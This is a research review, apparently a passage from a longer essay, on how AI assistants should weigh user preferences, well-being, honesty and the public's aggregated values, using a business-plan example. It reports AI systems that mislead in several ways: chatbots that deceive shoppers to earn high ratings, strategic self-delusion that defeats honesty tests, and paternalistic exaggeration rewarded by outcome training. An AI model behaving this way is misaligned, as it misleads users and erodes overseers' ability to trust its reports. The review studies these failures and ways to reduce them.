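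In their main test, a chatbot helped customers in a shop choose among three products. The chatbot could see the specifications, but customers had to ask which products met their requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution. Customers who bought nothing scored 0, and those whose purchase lacked the required feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who spent $1,250 when a suitable set cost $1,000 scored 0.8. For training, a language model played the customers and evaluators and simulated the outcomes. With immediate feedback, a small model, Llama-2-7B, reached a satisfaction rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while its customers' average score fell to −0.71. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction was 0.41 and the customers' score was 0.18. The customers' score was still 0.12 when Llama-2-7B simulated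 the outcomes itself.

Liang and colleagues then asked 200 people to shop with help from one of two versions of another small model, Llama-3-8B. Participants rated the service, learned whether anything they had bought met the requirement, rated the service again and decided whether to return the item.

| Average result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the decision (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
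| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Customer's score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choices to return the item | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the two versions almost equally straight after the decision, so a developer who looked only at those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more truthful one. Hindsight training in the shop also improved results on general tests. It raised average accuracy on one set of hallucination tests from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate feedback lowered it to 0.43. Hindsight training improved a measure of sycophancy only slightly.

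Shopping suits the method unusually well, because the experimenters gave participants their requirement and a television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't. A decision to resign from a job is harder to judge, because its consequences unfold over years and a sound plan can fail through bad luck. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping the simulation after N steps can distort the comparison of two assistants by at most γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ). Here R is the gap between the best and worst possible result in one step, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much less each later step counts. The largest possible difference over all time is R / (1 − γ), so the simulation misses at most a fraction γ^(N+1) of it. If each step is a month and γ is 0.99, a simulation that stops after twelve steps could miss 88 per cent of that difference. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for a career decision than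 for a purchase whose results are soon known.

Feedback given in hindsight can also favour cautious advice. Participants who bought nothing received no further information. Similarly, a user whom B talks out of resigning never learns whether the business would have succeeded, and has little reason to rate B poorly. A simulator could show that user what might have happened, but the feedback would then depend on the simulator's guess.

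### A mode that aims at well-being

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that every provider offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that it trains and tests for users' long-term well-being. Providers would still optimise for immediate preference in work such as coding and summarising, where people can judge the result on the spot. In the new mode, users would choose a role for the assistant: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks them through with the user, or a coach that challenges the user when it matters.

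The main measurements would come from voluntary follow-ups, in which users report regret, clarity and progress towards their goals days or weeks after a conversation. These measurements could become training signals once researchers had validated them. Studies of whole groups could add established questionnaires, such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale. Anderson and colleagues also want tests of whether a model can support someone emotionally without endorsing a doubtful claim, and of whether repeated conversations entrench a belief or deepen reliance on the assistant. Providers would repeat the tests after major updates and check whether some groups of users get more agreement than others.

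Follow-ups produce little data, and it arrives late, so Anderson and colleagues suggest three other training signals, each requiring more resources than the last. The first would score single answers for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's perspective. The second would come from a model that predicts, partway through a conversation, how it will turn out. The third would compare whole conversations by their later results. In one of their examples, a user keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous signals from a romantic interest. "They're probably just busy" may be a fine answer once, but hearing it for weeks can delay an honest look at the situation. Ratings of single answers would not penalise this repetition.

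The proposal reports no trial of such a mode, and its measures mix two of the targets that Gabriel separated. Regret comes close to informed preference, because it records what people think of their choice once they know more. Life satisfaction measures well-being, and a person can knowingly accept a lower score to care for a sick parent or finish a novel. If the two measures disagree, a developer who trains on life satisfaction is not serving what that person would want on reflection.

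Another way to learn considered preferences is to infer them from past choices. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models do this. They showed nine models the choices of an invented user who always preferred, for example, formally worded options that avoided harm to informally worded ones that put justice first. They then swapped the styles and asked which option the user would choose. The models picked the option with the user's preferred value only 30 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Telling them to look for the underlying value raised the rate somewhat, but it stayed below 50 per cent. The user's past choices could be explained equally well by value or by style, so predicting from style was not a logical error. Later models may also do better. Still, the result counts against assuming that a model will find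 the value behind a user's choices unprompted.

### Whether there is one informed self

Loeb (1995) traces the appeal of full-information theories to cases in which someone learns more, wants something different as a result, and seems to have made progress. In Lonnie's case, learning one fact, that he is dehydrated, changes what he wants but leaves him much the same person. Critics focus on choices where full information would change the person as well.

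The philosopher David Sobel raised several of these objections in 1994. A person's outlook changes over a lifetime, so the informed version of the user at 30 may advise resigning while the informed version at 60 advises staying. Picking one is arbitrary, and combining them requires deciding how much weight to give each. Sobel also argued that people can evaluate some lives only by living them, and that living one can leave a person unable to judge another fairly. He considered an adviser who lives every possible life in turn, forgets each before the next begins, and recovers all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life differs from having lived it, and the process might drive the adviser mad. An adviser used to near-perfect knowledge might also conclude that the limited person it advises would be better off dead.

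Rosati (1995), who named these theories "Ideal Advisor" accounts, doubts that such an adviser is coherent. In a review of her article, Norlin (1995) explains that someone can compare two ice cream flavours because eating one doesn't change their tastes. They can't compare a life of close attention to other people with a life of indifference to them in the same way, because appreciating each life requires being a different kind of person. An adviser who could fully appreciate both would have no settled character from which to prefer either. Life as a cautious employee and life as an entrepreneur may differ in a similar way, though less starkly.

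Even a coherent adviser might have no authority over the actual person. The adviser must feel sympathy for friends to understand how it hurts them when someone freely points out their failings. If the actual person lacks this sympathy, Rosati sees no reason why the adviser's wishes should matter to that person. Norlin compares this to telling someone who hates chocolate to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary version of them craves it.

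Defenders have mostly replied by asking less of the adviser. Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such a being is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible, and suggests replacing "all there is to know" with all the person can know. On the adviser's authority, Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, proposes counting a person's ideals as part of what motivates them, so that an adviser who appeals to those ideals appeals to something the person already cares about. crazy88's post replaces the single adviser with a parliament, an idea it takes from Bostrom. Many versions of one person, extrapolated from different times of life and along different paths, vote and trade support. This combines conflicting advice and makes the cycle of amnesia unnecessary. But the post doesn't answer the "better off dead" objection, and someone would still have to appoint the members,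 since a random selection would produce a mad majority if most paths led to madness.

The post adds that a method for learning what is good for people can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, whereas a theory that defines what is good for them must be right in every case. This reply is strong when applied to an assistant, which only needs to give better advice than it would by following people's momentary preferences.

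Giving a user all the facts doesn't settle what they would want on reflection, because the order in which they hear them can matter. Suppose the user is deciding whether to resign and start a business. One truthful adviser could begin with stories of people whose businesses failed, and another with stories of people who never left a job they hated. Even after hearing everything, the user might reach a different settled view in each case, and the facts alone would not show which order was right. *On the limits of idealized values* concludes that, without strong assumptions about how people would turn out, idealised values are a poor candidate for a standard with special authority. People can decide how far to trust various processes of reflection, but to some extent they have to create the self whose values they will follow. A developer who picks the process makes part of that decision for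 them. The problem is smallest where the user would reach the same view through nearly any process. Almost any version of the user would want to know about a mistake in the business's projected costs, but different versions may well disagree about whether to resign.

### Who estimates what the user would want

Berlin's warning about rulers who speak for people's "real" selves applies to a company that trains a model on its own estimate of what users would want on reflection. Harsanyi himself admitted that people often lack reliable information about one another's manifest preferences and, even more so, about their true ones. Railton noted that giving people the information needed to find out what they would want can change the wants it was meant to reveal.

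Anderson and colleagues answer the charge of paternalism by appealing to consent and openness. Users choose the mode, can leave it, and can override any advice. When the assistant disagrees, it briefly explains why, citing the user's stated goals or evidence, and the provider publishes what it trained the mode to achieve. Anderson and colleagues concede that defaults, labels and interface design can still steer people, and ask for audits of these as well. However, users decide whether to opt in based on what they want at the moment. A user who has asked only for encouragement is unlikely to select a coach, so a voluntary mode may miss many of the people it could help most. Turning it on by default would reach them but weaken the argument from consent.

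Asking users later is a better safeguard than good intentions, because users can contradict a prediction about what they would want. If a company predicts that people will be glad to have heard about the mistake, it can ask them three months later and may find it was wrong. But an assistant could still gradually bring its users round to its own view of a good life and then win their approval, like the system that converted Bob. Agreement is therefore more convincing from people who have had little exposure to the assistant.

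Harsanyi also argued that people value free choice for its own sake, and he gave it a positive utility V. If one course of action would produce an outcome worth W1 and another a lesser outcome worth W2, he counted the second as equally permissible whenever W2 + V is at least W1. He was objecting to moral codes that regulate every hour of the day, but an assistant could apply the same limit to its advice. Suppose staying in the job is worth 10 to the user, resigning is worth 8 and making the decision freely is worth 3. Freely choosing to resign is then worth 11, so the assistant has no case for manoeuvring the user into staying. It can still mention the drawbacks of resigning, since correct information leaves the choice with the user.

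### What the assistant would need to know

An assistant built on this view would usually respond to the business plan with answer B, because correcting the costs serves the user's own aim. It might also suggest that the user redo the forecast before resigning, but it would not tell them to stay in the job unless it had good reason to think their wish to leave would fade on reflection. If the user worked through the new figures and still wanted to leave, the assistant would help them do so.

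To advise on the resignation itself, the assistant would need far more than the cost table. It would need to know how long the user's savings would last, who else depends on the income, and how the user feels about the job and about failure, which Mill would leave to the user's own judgement. It would also need some idea of which desires the user endorses. Much of this is private, and the user may not know some of it. The assistant can ask and let the user decline to answer, which takes less work and is less intrusive than building a detailed profile in order to guess.

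The same view would sometimes favour answer A. Suppose the user has already resigned, can no longer change the costs and has to face investors in an hour. Looking back, this person might prefer to have heard warm, confident and even exaggerated praise, and to have learned of the mistake the next day. An assistant that served only considered preferences would then have a reason to mislead the user, which people who put honesty before preferences would not accept.

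## The view that truth and honesty come before anyone's preferences

Some researchers hold that accuracy and honesty should come before preferences rather than be weighed against them. The hundred raters who compared answers A and B could help decide how warmly an assistant should speak, but their 70 to 30 vote does not affect whether the cost table contains a mistake. On this view, an assistant also should not tell a comforting lie, even if the user might later be glad of it.

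### Truthfulness and honesty

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) is an early statement of this position. It calls an AI system truthful if what it states is true, and honest if it states only what it believes. An honest system with false beliefs is not truthful. An assistant that praises a business plan because it missed a mistake in it is honest but wrong. If it noticed the mistake and praises the plan anyway, it is dishonest. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) calls missing the mistake incompetence, and adds that honesty has no working definition where researchers cannot tell what a model judges to be true.

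Partly for that reason, Evans and colleagues chose truthfulness as their main standard. A judge can compare a statement with the facts without knowing what the system believes. They also worried about "strategic delusion". If training rewards praise for bad plans and penalises statements that contradict the system's beliefs, the system can satisfy both conditions by coming to believe that bad plans are good. It would then pass every test of honesty while misleading its users.

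Nobody can require a system to say only what is true, because neither the system nor its judges always know. Evans and colleagues therefore proposed banning negligent falsehoods, which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system of the time could feasibly have recognised this. The judge considers what information the system had, but not why it made the statement. An assistant would be negligent if the user pasted in the cost table and it confirmed a wrong total, but not if the error lay in a supplier's quote that it had no reason to doubt.

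The ban covers only false statements, so an assistant could truthfully praise the product and leave out the costs. Evans and colleagues accepted this gap because a narrow rule is easier to enforce and users can ask follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would change their mind. Anthropic's guidance for its Claude models, which *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces, also rules out false impressions created by technically true statements or selective emphasis. Anthropic does not formally make honesty an absolute rule, but wants it to work much like one.

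### Stricter standards than for people

Laws against falsehood often require an intention to deceive, demonstrable harm, or both. Evans and colleagues pointed out that it may be unclear whether an AI system has intentions, and that tracing harm from a single statement takes a lot of work. Social pressure is weaker too, because a program's behaviour need not depend on its reputation. A company that wants its staff to lie risks a whistleblower, but one program can lie to millions of people without an accomplice. It can also tell falsehoods only to people who know too little to notice them.

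They also expected a strict standard of truthfulness to have fewer drawbacks for machines than for people. Few people could avoid every white lie and every claim that experts think is probably false, but developers may eventually build systems that can. Auditors could check a system's recorded statements, whereas checking what people say would require constant surveillance. A right to lie also matters less for a program than for people, who use it to protect their privacy.

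The argument from trust best explains why a user's consent might not be enough to justify lying to them. People who cannot tell an assistant's true statements from its false ones have to trust both less. If an assistant tells kind lies to users who want them, everyone else has less reason to believe its sincere praise.

### Competence within limits

Kazeev and Phan (2026) turn this priority into a general proposal for training in *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*. They want developers to stop aiming at aggregated preferences and adopt four minimum requirements instead. Competence, which means solving the user's actual problem, is the objective, while accuracy, honesty and lawfulness are constraints. Training would rule out every answer that breaks a constraint, then favour the most competent of the rest. Refusing always satisfies the constraints, so it is the fallback when no useful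 answer does.

| Requirement | What an answer has to match | With the business plan |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Results, on a measure fixed in advance | Whether people who follow such advice build businesses that last |
| Accuracy | The facts | Whether the costs are right |
| Honesty | The model's own estimates | Whether the assistant sounds as confident as it is |
| Lawfulness | Rules that apply predictably to everyone | Whether the assistant refuses to help bribe an inspector |

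Kazeev and Phan describe the floor of truth and honesty as what people aspire to. People say they want accurate and honest assistants, but tend to reward agreeable ones in the moment. This position resembles the view that considered preferences should decide, but Kazeev and Phan do not let even considered preferences override the floor. Unlike their system, one that followed Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition would deceive people if it concluded that an idealised humanity approved of well-meant lies.

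People who hold this view still want models to adapt to users, as long as the models stay truthful and honest. A model can adapt to form and context, such as the user's language, dietary customs, or which country's law applies when someone asks whether a contract is enforceable. It can also adapt on substance where people disagree and no outside test shows that one side is right, as with economic growth and conservation, or independence and duty to family. On these questions, they think an assistant should present the range of reasonable views or fit its advice to the user's own values.

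A language model should not treat bribery as acceptable just because it is common locally. Kazeev and Phan cite a survey in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. They see such answers as sensible adaptations to bad institutions. A model that learned from these answers would write the scripts and excuses that help bribery continue.

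### Deceiving people for their own good

A developer could reward good outcomes instead of approval. Kazeev and Phan favour this, but warn that it can reward deception in a different way. Patients follow a treatment more reliably when they are overconfident in it, and a runner may train harder after an exaggerated compliment. A model rewarded only for results would learn to use such effects.

In the earlier example, where the business had a 30 per cent chance of success, resigning was worth −4 to the user on average and staying in the job 0. If the assistant gives the true odds, perhaps half of such users resign, for an average result of −2. If it says that the business is certain to fail, perhaps one in ten resigns, for an average of −0.4, so training on outcomes would favour the exaggeration.

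Kazeev and Phan therefore call sycophancy and paternalism mirror images. A sycophantic assistant deceives people to win their approval, and a paternalistic one deceives them to improve their results. Weighing honesty against other goods would not reliably prevent either. If the developer subtracts 1 point for a lie, the exaggeration scores −1.4, which is still higher than the truth scores. Subtracting 2 points would stop this lie, but not one that improved the result by 3. A constraint against lying rules out a lie however much good it would do.

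The calculation shows that users who hear the true odds end up worse off on average. Someone who cares only about results could see this as an argument against requiring honesty, but Kazeev and Phan accept the loss. A defender can add that the model's forecast may be wrong, and that a user who hears only the exaggeration cannot discover this.

### Training against something other than approval

Developers can already reward proofs that a program can verify and code that passes its tests. Kazeev and Phan propose extending this to forecasts. A model could estimate the chance that a business will survive for two years, and the developer could later score the estimate with a proper scoring rule, under which a model gets the best average score by reporting its real estimate. Fixing the measure before the model answers makes it harder to choose a favourable one afterwards. They note that a model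 cannot change an outcome through flattery, though it can still exploit flaws in how people measure the outcome.

For honesty, Kazeev and Phan suggest comparing the confidence a model states with the probabilities it computes internally. A tester could show the model the same business plan twice, once as an owner hoping for approval and once as a sceptical lender. If the stated confidence is higher for the owner but the internal estimate is the same, the model is adjusting its words to its audience. Kazeev and Phan do not report trying any of these methods, and the comparison works only where researchers can read the internal estimate.

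Researchers can test honesty more directly when they know exactly what the model knows. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026) gave eight models the role of an adviser who gains from misleading the user somewhat. Game theory predicts that a self-interested adviser would reveal only part of what it knows. All eight models revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much as predicted, and telling them to maximise their own payoff instead of being honest made almost no difference. This may partly be because some models couldn't work out the strategic message, since those without extended reasoning almost never produced it even after a hint.

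### A reward that needs no answer key

Developers often lack an answer key. In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) tried to reward honesty without one. They adapted the Bayesian truth serum, a survey method Dražen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer, and the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. The reasoning is that people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so someone who holds an opinion should expect it to be more common than the group predicts, and can expect to score best by reporting it.

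The respondents are 64 answers that one model generates to the same true/false question after a user has voiced an opinion on it. An answer's score is ln(actual share / predicted share), plus a second score for predicting the shares well. Suppose the user insists that a false claim is true, 40 of the 64 answers say "false", and all of them predicted an even split. The first part of the score is then ln(0.625/0.5), or about 0.22, for "false" and ln(0.375/0.5), or about −0.29, for "true". Training makes "false" more likely, although nobody has labelled either answer as correct. If all 64 had predicted 80 per cent "false", the signs would reverse and training would favour agreeing with the user. The method depends on good predictions, which is why it rewards them as well.

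Mytsyk and colleagues assume that each response acts like a respondent who has a private hint of what the model believes and tries to maximise its own score. They also assume that each hint carries some information about the others, and that sycophancy affects only the answer, so a response either reports its hint or, with some fixed probability, repeats the user's view. They then prove that honest predictions score best, that in a large enough group a sycophantic answer scores lower on average than an honest one, and that a group cannot raise the scores of its answers by agreeing on a rule other than honesty. They do not prove that training reduces sycophancy. A group in which every response stated the opposite of its belief would score as well for its answers as an honest group, and one that unanimously and confidently followed the user would score zero and learn nothing.

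In the main experiment, a model with 3 billion parameters changed its answer on 23 per cent of test questions when the user stated an opinion. After training with the truth serum, it did so on 4 per cent, and its accuracy under that pressure rose from 80 to 93 per cent. Three of four other small models showed no significant improvement on this test. A simpler method that trained on correct answers cut the rate to 1 per cent with about one eightieth of the computing power, so the truth serum makes sense mainly where correct answers are scarce.

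The experiment also raises doubts about the theory, because rewarding only the predictions reduced sycophancy almost as much, even though this should put no pressure on the answers. Mytsyk and colleagues cannot explain why. They ran each version once, on questions with fixed answers, so the results are weak evidence about paragraphs of advice. The method also rewards answers that match the model's beliefs. If the model wrongly thought that the cost table was correct, this training could teach it to keep saying so to a user who had found the mistake.

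### Requests without a checkable answer

Much of what people ask an assistant has no answer that a program or a later event could confirm. When outcomes can't be checked, Kazeev and Phan would use measures that correlate with them, or evaluate the process by checking whether the assistant gathered the right facts, reasoned coherently and changed its mind when the evidence changed. But somebody has to judge coherence, and if the judges are raters, or models trained on raters' choices, a preference for fluent and agreeable answers can influence the assessment again.

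Evans and colleagues ask less of the judges. On questions that the evidence leaves open, they would allow any view stated with suitable doubt and penalise only overconfidence. They also fear that political interests could capture the judging bodies and use them for censorship. Their rule is workable for a single claim about costs, but it gives little guidance on which of several honest and accurate answers would help the user most.

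### Whether the floor is itself a choice of values

Critics can reply that accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness are values too, and that a particular culture has ranked them first. Kazeev and Phan grant that their defence comes from within a tradition, but answer that each requirement has a benchmark outside anyone's preferences, while a view about, say, gender roles does not. Such benchmarks let people measure the four requirements without a vote, but they don't show that the requirements should override the result of one. The length of an answer can also be measured, but that is no reason to put it ahead of users' preferences.

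Their better argument is that the four requirements help with almost any goal. A wrong cost figure, for example, makes it harder for users to get whatever they want. This is persuasive for accuracy but less so for honesty, because in their own example of the patient, a falsehood serves the person's goal. The case for honesty then has to rest on trust between users and assistants, or on a moral objection to deceiving people.

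The floor also excludes less than Kazeev and Phan suggest. They write that such commitments keep a model from endorsing caste segregation and domestic violence. But an assistant could advise a family to marry only within its caste without stating a falsehood, hiding its opinion or breaking a law. To rule that out, a developer needs a principle of equality, which is not among the four.

### Support, tact and sales pitches

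Strict honesty could also fail people who need support. Evans and colleagues considered a counsellor who says something false to keep a person with impaired judgement from coming to harm, and a white lie about a haircut. An assistant can decline to comment on a haircut, but it has to do so consistently, because users could infer its opinion if it declined only when the haircut was bad. Evans and colleagues were also open to narrow exceptions, provided that AI systems were truthful about when they might say false things.

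Kazeev and Phan allow no lies of this kind, but they let an assistant choose its framing, its emphasis and when to say things, as an honest doctor does. This answers much of the complaint, because people who missed GPT‑4o's warmth could have a warm assistant that never told them anything false. But emphasis can also mislead. Nine sentences about the user's courage and one about the downsides might suggest that the downsides hardly matter, and Anthropic's broader definition would forbid creating that impression.

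The floor is also less firm in practice than "non-negotiable" suggests. Kazeev and Phan call absolute honesty utopian, because users will abandon an assistant that scolds them for wanting a sales pitch. They settle for a standard higher than the surrounding society's, to be tightened as institutions allow. The assistant may write a persuasive pitch, but may not invent a customer's testimonial or assert something it internally represents as false. One defence is that the pitch is the user's speech, not the assistant's. But pitches routinely leave out a product's faults, and Kazeev and Phan's own definition of honesty rules out strategic omission for the sake of approval. In this case, what users will tolerate partly determines how honest the model is.

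### What the assistant would answer

For the business plan, this view favours answer B, whatever the user chose before. A user who has asked for encouragement would get the correction in a kind tone. If the user has forbidden criticism, the assistant could decline to assess the plan, but it could not say that the costs were sound. It would give its real estimate of the risk, without lowering it to please the user or raising it to frighten them. Resigning involves a trade-off between security and independence, so the assistant would set out the considerations and leave the decision to the user.

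If the correction in B is wrong, the assistant has been honest but not truthful. Under Evans and colleagues' standard, its fault would depend on whether it could have recognised the error and how confidently it spoke.

The user who has already resigned and meets investors in an hour is a harder case. The assistant could begin with the plan's real strengths and stay calm and brief, but it could not offer exaggerated praise, even if the user might later be glad to have heard it. Although staying quiet until the next day would satisfy a narrow ban on false statements, the assistant has a strong reason to mention the mistake in the costs before the meeting. Otherwise, the investors would be deciding on a wrong figure that the user had presented in good faith.

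## The view that the public's values should be combined fairly

Requiring an assistant to be accurate and honest leaves much of its behaviour open, such as how it should discuss abortion, how blunt it should be with someone who is grieving, and how much risk it should treat as sensible for a parent with modest savings. Hundreds of millions of people use the same few models, so whoever decides these questions decides them for all of them. Supporters of public input conclude that the public should decide, through a procedure that counts people's values fairly. Much of their research concerns aggregation, which means using a rule to turn many people's differing preferences into one target.

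### Why everyone should have a say

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale compare AI companies with social media platforms. The platforms presented themselves as neutral, although their rules for removing and ranking posts contained judgements about what people should see. By the time this became clear, the platforms had grown too powerful for people to avoid. AI companies promise models that are "helpful, honest, and harmless", but the companies decide what those words mean in practice. The argument also covers people who never use an assistant, such as the investors in the business-plan example, who have an interest in what the assistant tells the founder.

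González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that a varied group of raters should produce more reliable models as well as fairer ones, because people in different social positions notice different mistakes. Primatologists, for example, long explained animal hierarchies mainly through the behaviour of males, and the bias became apparent only when more women entered the field. Likewise, a rater who has run a small shop may see at once that the plan's costs are wrong. This supports recruiting varied raters, but it does not show that their votes should count equally, because if only one rater in a hundred finds a mistake, that rater's objection matters because it is correct.

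### Whose opinions models match

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center polls. They compared the probability a model gave each option with the share of Americans who chose it, both overall and in 60 demographic groups. Their measure takes the order of the options into account. If everyone answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always answers "a fair amount" is one step away out of a possible three, so it scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A model that always answers "not at all" scores 0.

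All 60 groups resembled the general population more closely than any model did. Models without feedback training came closest to moderates and people on lower incomes, while OpenAI's models trained on human feedback moved towards liberal, educated and wealthy people. One of these, text-davinci-003, matched both very liberal and very conservative respondents less well (0.71 and 0.66) than the untuned model ada did (0.79 and 0.81), partly because it gave almost all its probability to one option. It expressed approval of Joe Biden more than 99 per cent of the time, a higher rate than even Democrats showed. People over 65 and widowed people matched poorly with all nine models. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group helped only modestly.

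Developers have long since replaced these models, but later work found similar effects. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, reports that current methods of training models to follow instructions make them worse at matching a population's spread of answers and at adopting a requested point of view. A Meta study from the same year, which accompanied the Community Alignment dataset, surveyed representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Their preferences varied considerably more than the answers of 21 leading models.

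A good overall match can hide large errors. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the example of two groups of equal size, where 80 per cent of one and 20 per cent of the other prefer option A. A model that reverses these figures misrepresents both groups badly, yet its overall prediction of 50 per cent is correct. Comparing the model with smaller groups reveals such errors, but surveys include fewer people from each. Demographic groups may also be the wrong groups to compare. Sorensen grouped raters by values inferred from their judgements, and these groups predicted raters' choices far better than the same number of demographic groups did. A panel balanced by age and income could therefore leave out important disagreements.

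### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

Matching the population is only one way to take account of disagreement. Pluralistic alignment means building models that represent or adapt to differing values instead of averaging them. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms. Suppose a user asks whether it is irresponsible for a parent to leave a steady job to start a business, and 50 per cent of people surveyed say it depends on savings, 30 per cent say yes and 20 per cent say no.

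| Form | What the model does | With this question |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Presents every reasonable answer | Explains all three views |
| Steerable pluralism | Answers faithfully from a requested perspective | Puts family security first, if the user asks for that |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population does | Says "yes" in 30 per cent of conversations |

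Overton pluralism takes its name from the Overton window, the political science term for the range of views the public considers acceptable at a given time. The approach suits advice because the user sees the considerations on each side. However, someone must decide which views are reasonable, and too wide a window makes weak claims seem as credible as strong ones. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that the model also state how much support each view has, though they note that models struggle with this. An earlier system, Modular Pluralism, gathered views from several models trained on different communities and had another model summarise them. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train one small model to present the range of views by itself.

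Steerable pluralism gives users more control, but someone must decide which perspectives to allow, and a request for "a conservative view" can produce a stereotype. Distributional pluralism is useful when researchers want to simulate a survey. It is much less suitable for advice, because chance would determine which one parent in five heard that leaving the job was fine. It also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. The developer must also choose which population to match, and for a product used worldwide, that again means deciding whose values the model should reflect.

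Wu and Bodhwani found 29 works that aimed at one of these forms and tested it against an identified group of people. Only four concerned Overton pluralism, and all four used a whole population as their reference. There is therefore little evidence on whether people in particular countries or minorities find their own views in the answers under Overton pluralism, the form that best suits advice on contested questions.

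### What a vote leaves out

An assistant often needs a single default behaviour, so someone must combine preferences that conflict. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine individual preferences, shows which desirable properties are lost under different rules.

Suppose 60 people slightly prefer answer A and would gain 1 unit each from it, while 40 strongly prefer answer B, perhaps because their savings are at risk, and would gain 5 units each. A wins the vote 60 to 40, and a reward model trained on these choices scores A higher by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. The total gain is 60 units from A and 200 from B. The reward model has learned the votes correctly, but the votes do not measure how much each person would gain.

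Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a college-admissions assistant with mostly wealthy users. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for students from low-income families, so training on users' preferences removes the information. The majority gains a little convenience, but poorer students may lose the means to attend college. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only users' comparisons of responses can always rank those responses by average benefit, even with unlimited data.

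Asking people how strongly they feel would provide the missing information, but it would reward exaggeration. If the 60 supporters of A claimed a gain of 4 each, their total would rise to 240 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that serving whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) compares an answer worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but multiplying the two groups' benefits gives 4 for the first answer and 3 for the second, so a rule based on the product favours the answer that benefits everyone equally. With one comparison per person, a developer cannot tell a population that barely cares from one split into halves with strong, opposing preferences. Developers could instead ask each rater for two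 comparisons, which is enough to tell these populations apart under certain assumptions about how preferences are structured. The time a rater takes to choose may also give some indication of how strongly they feel.

### How the list of answers changes the winner

Reward learning can also rank an answer first even though it would lose a direct vote. Suppose answer A praises the business plan, B corrects the costs tactfully and C corrects them curtly. 55 people prefer A to B and B to C, while 45 prefer B to C and C to A. The table shows the share of people who prefer each answer to each rival.

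| Answer | Against A | Against B | Against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, praise | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| B, tactful correction | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| C, curt correction | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.45 |

Answer A beats each rival by 55 to 45. But Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary reward learning ranks answers by their average win rate, so B, which has the higher average, comes first. The proof assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often and that the reward model can give any answer any score. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these figures puts B's score about 0.53 above A's. The reward model therefore predicts that 63 per cent of people would choose B over A, when only 45 per cent would.

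This rule, the Borda count, can reasonably be defended here because B is nobody's last choice and 45 people like A least. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favours widely acceptable answers over answers with a narrower majority behind them. Critics object that it rewards blandness, since a distinctive answer that some people love and others hate scores poorly.

Developers may switch to another rule without noticing. Halpern and colleagues report that many well-known systems treat disagreement as noise and record only the majority's choice for each pair of answers. Training then favours the answer that wins the most pairwise contests, as the Copeland rule does. With the same 100 people, the winner becomes A.

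The result also depends on which answers are compared. Replace C with D, a gushing version of A, and suppose the 55 rank A over D over B while the 45 rank B over A over D. A's total is now 1.55 and B's is 0.90. A now wins easily, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. Whoever chooses the answers can therefore influence the result without excluding any raters.

Language models make this problem worse because they often generate many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that are similar to many others. The developer must first define which answers count as similar, and that definition can be disputed too.

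Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, found a similar effect when raters choose a favourite from a longer list. In their simulation, 60 per cent of people prefer concise answers and like all concise answers equally. If a list contains three concise answers and one verbose one, each concise answer gets 20 per cent of the choices and the verbose one gets 40. A learner that treats the four as unrelated options can therefore overestimate the popularity of verbosity. Standard training produced concise answers, as the majority wanted, when raters chose between two answers, but verbose ones when they chose from longer lists.

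Raters who understand the rule can also exploit it. In the first example, the 55 supporters of A could pretend to prefer the curt correction to the tactful one. B's total would fall to 0.90 and C's would rise to 1.00, leaving A first with 1.10. Paid contractors have little reason to do this, but a political campaign taking part in a public consultation might try it.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

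In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet four conditions at once. The rule must produce a consistent collective ranking from any set of individual rankings. If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must place that option higher. The collective order of two options must depend only on how people rank those two, and no single person's ranking may always decide the outcome.

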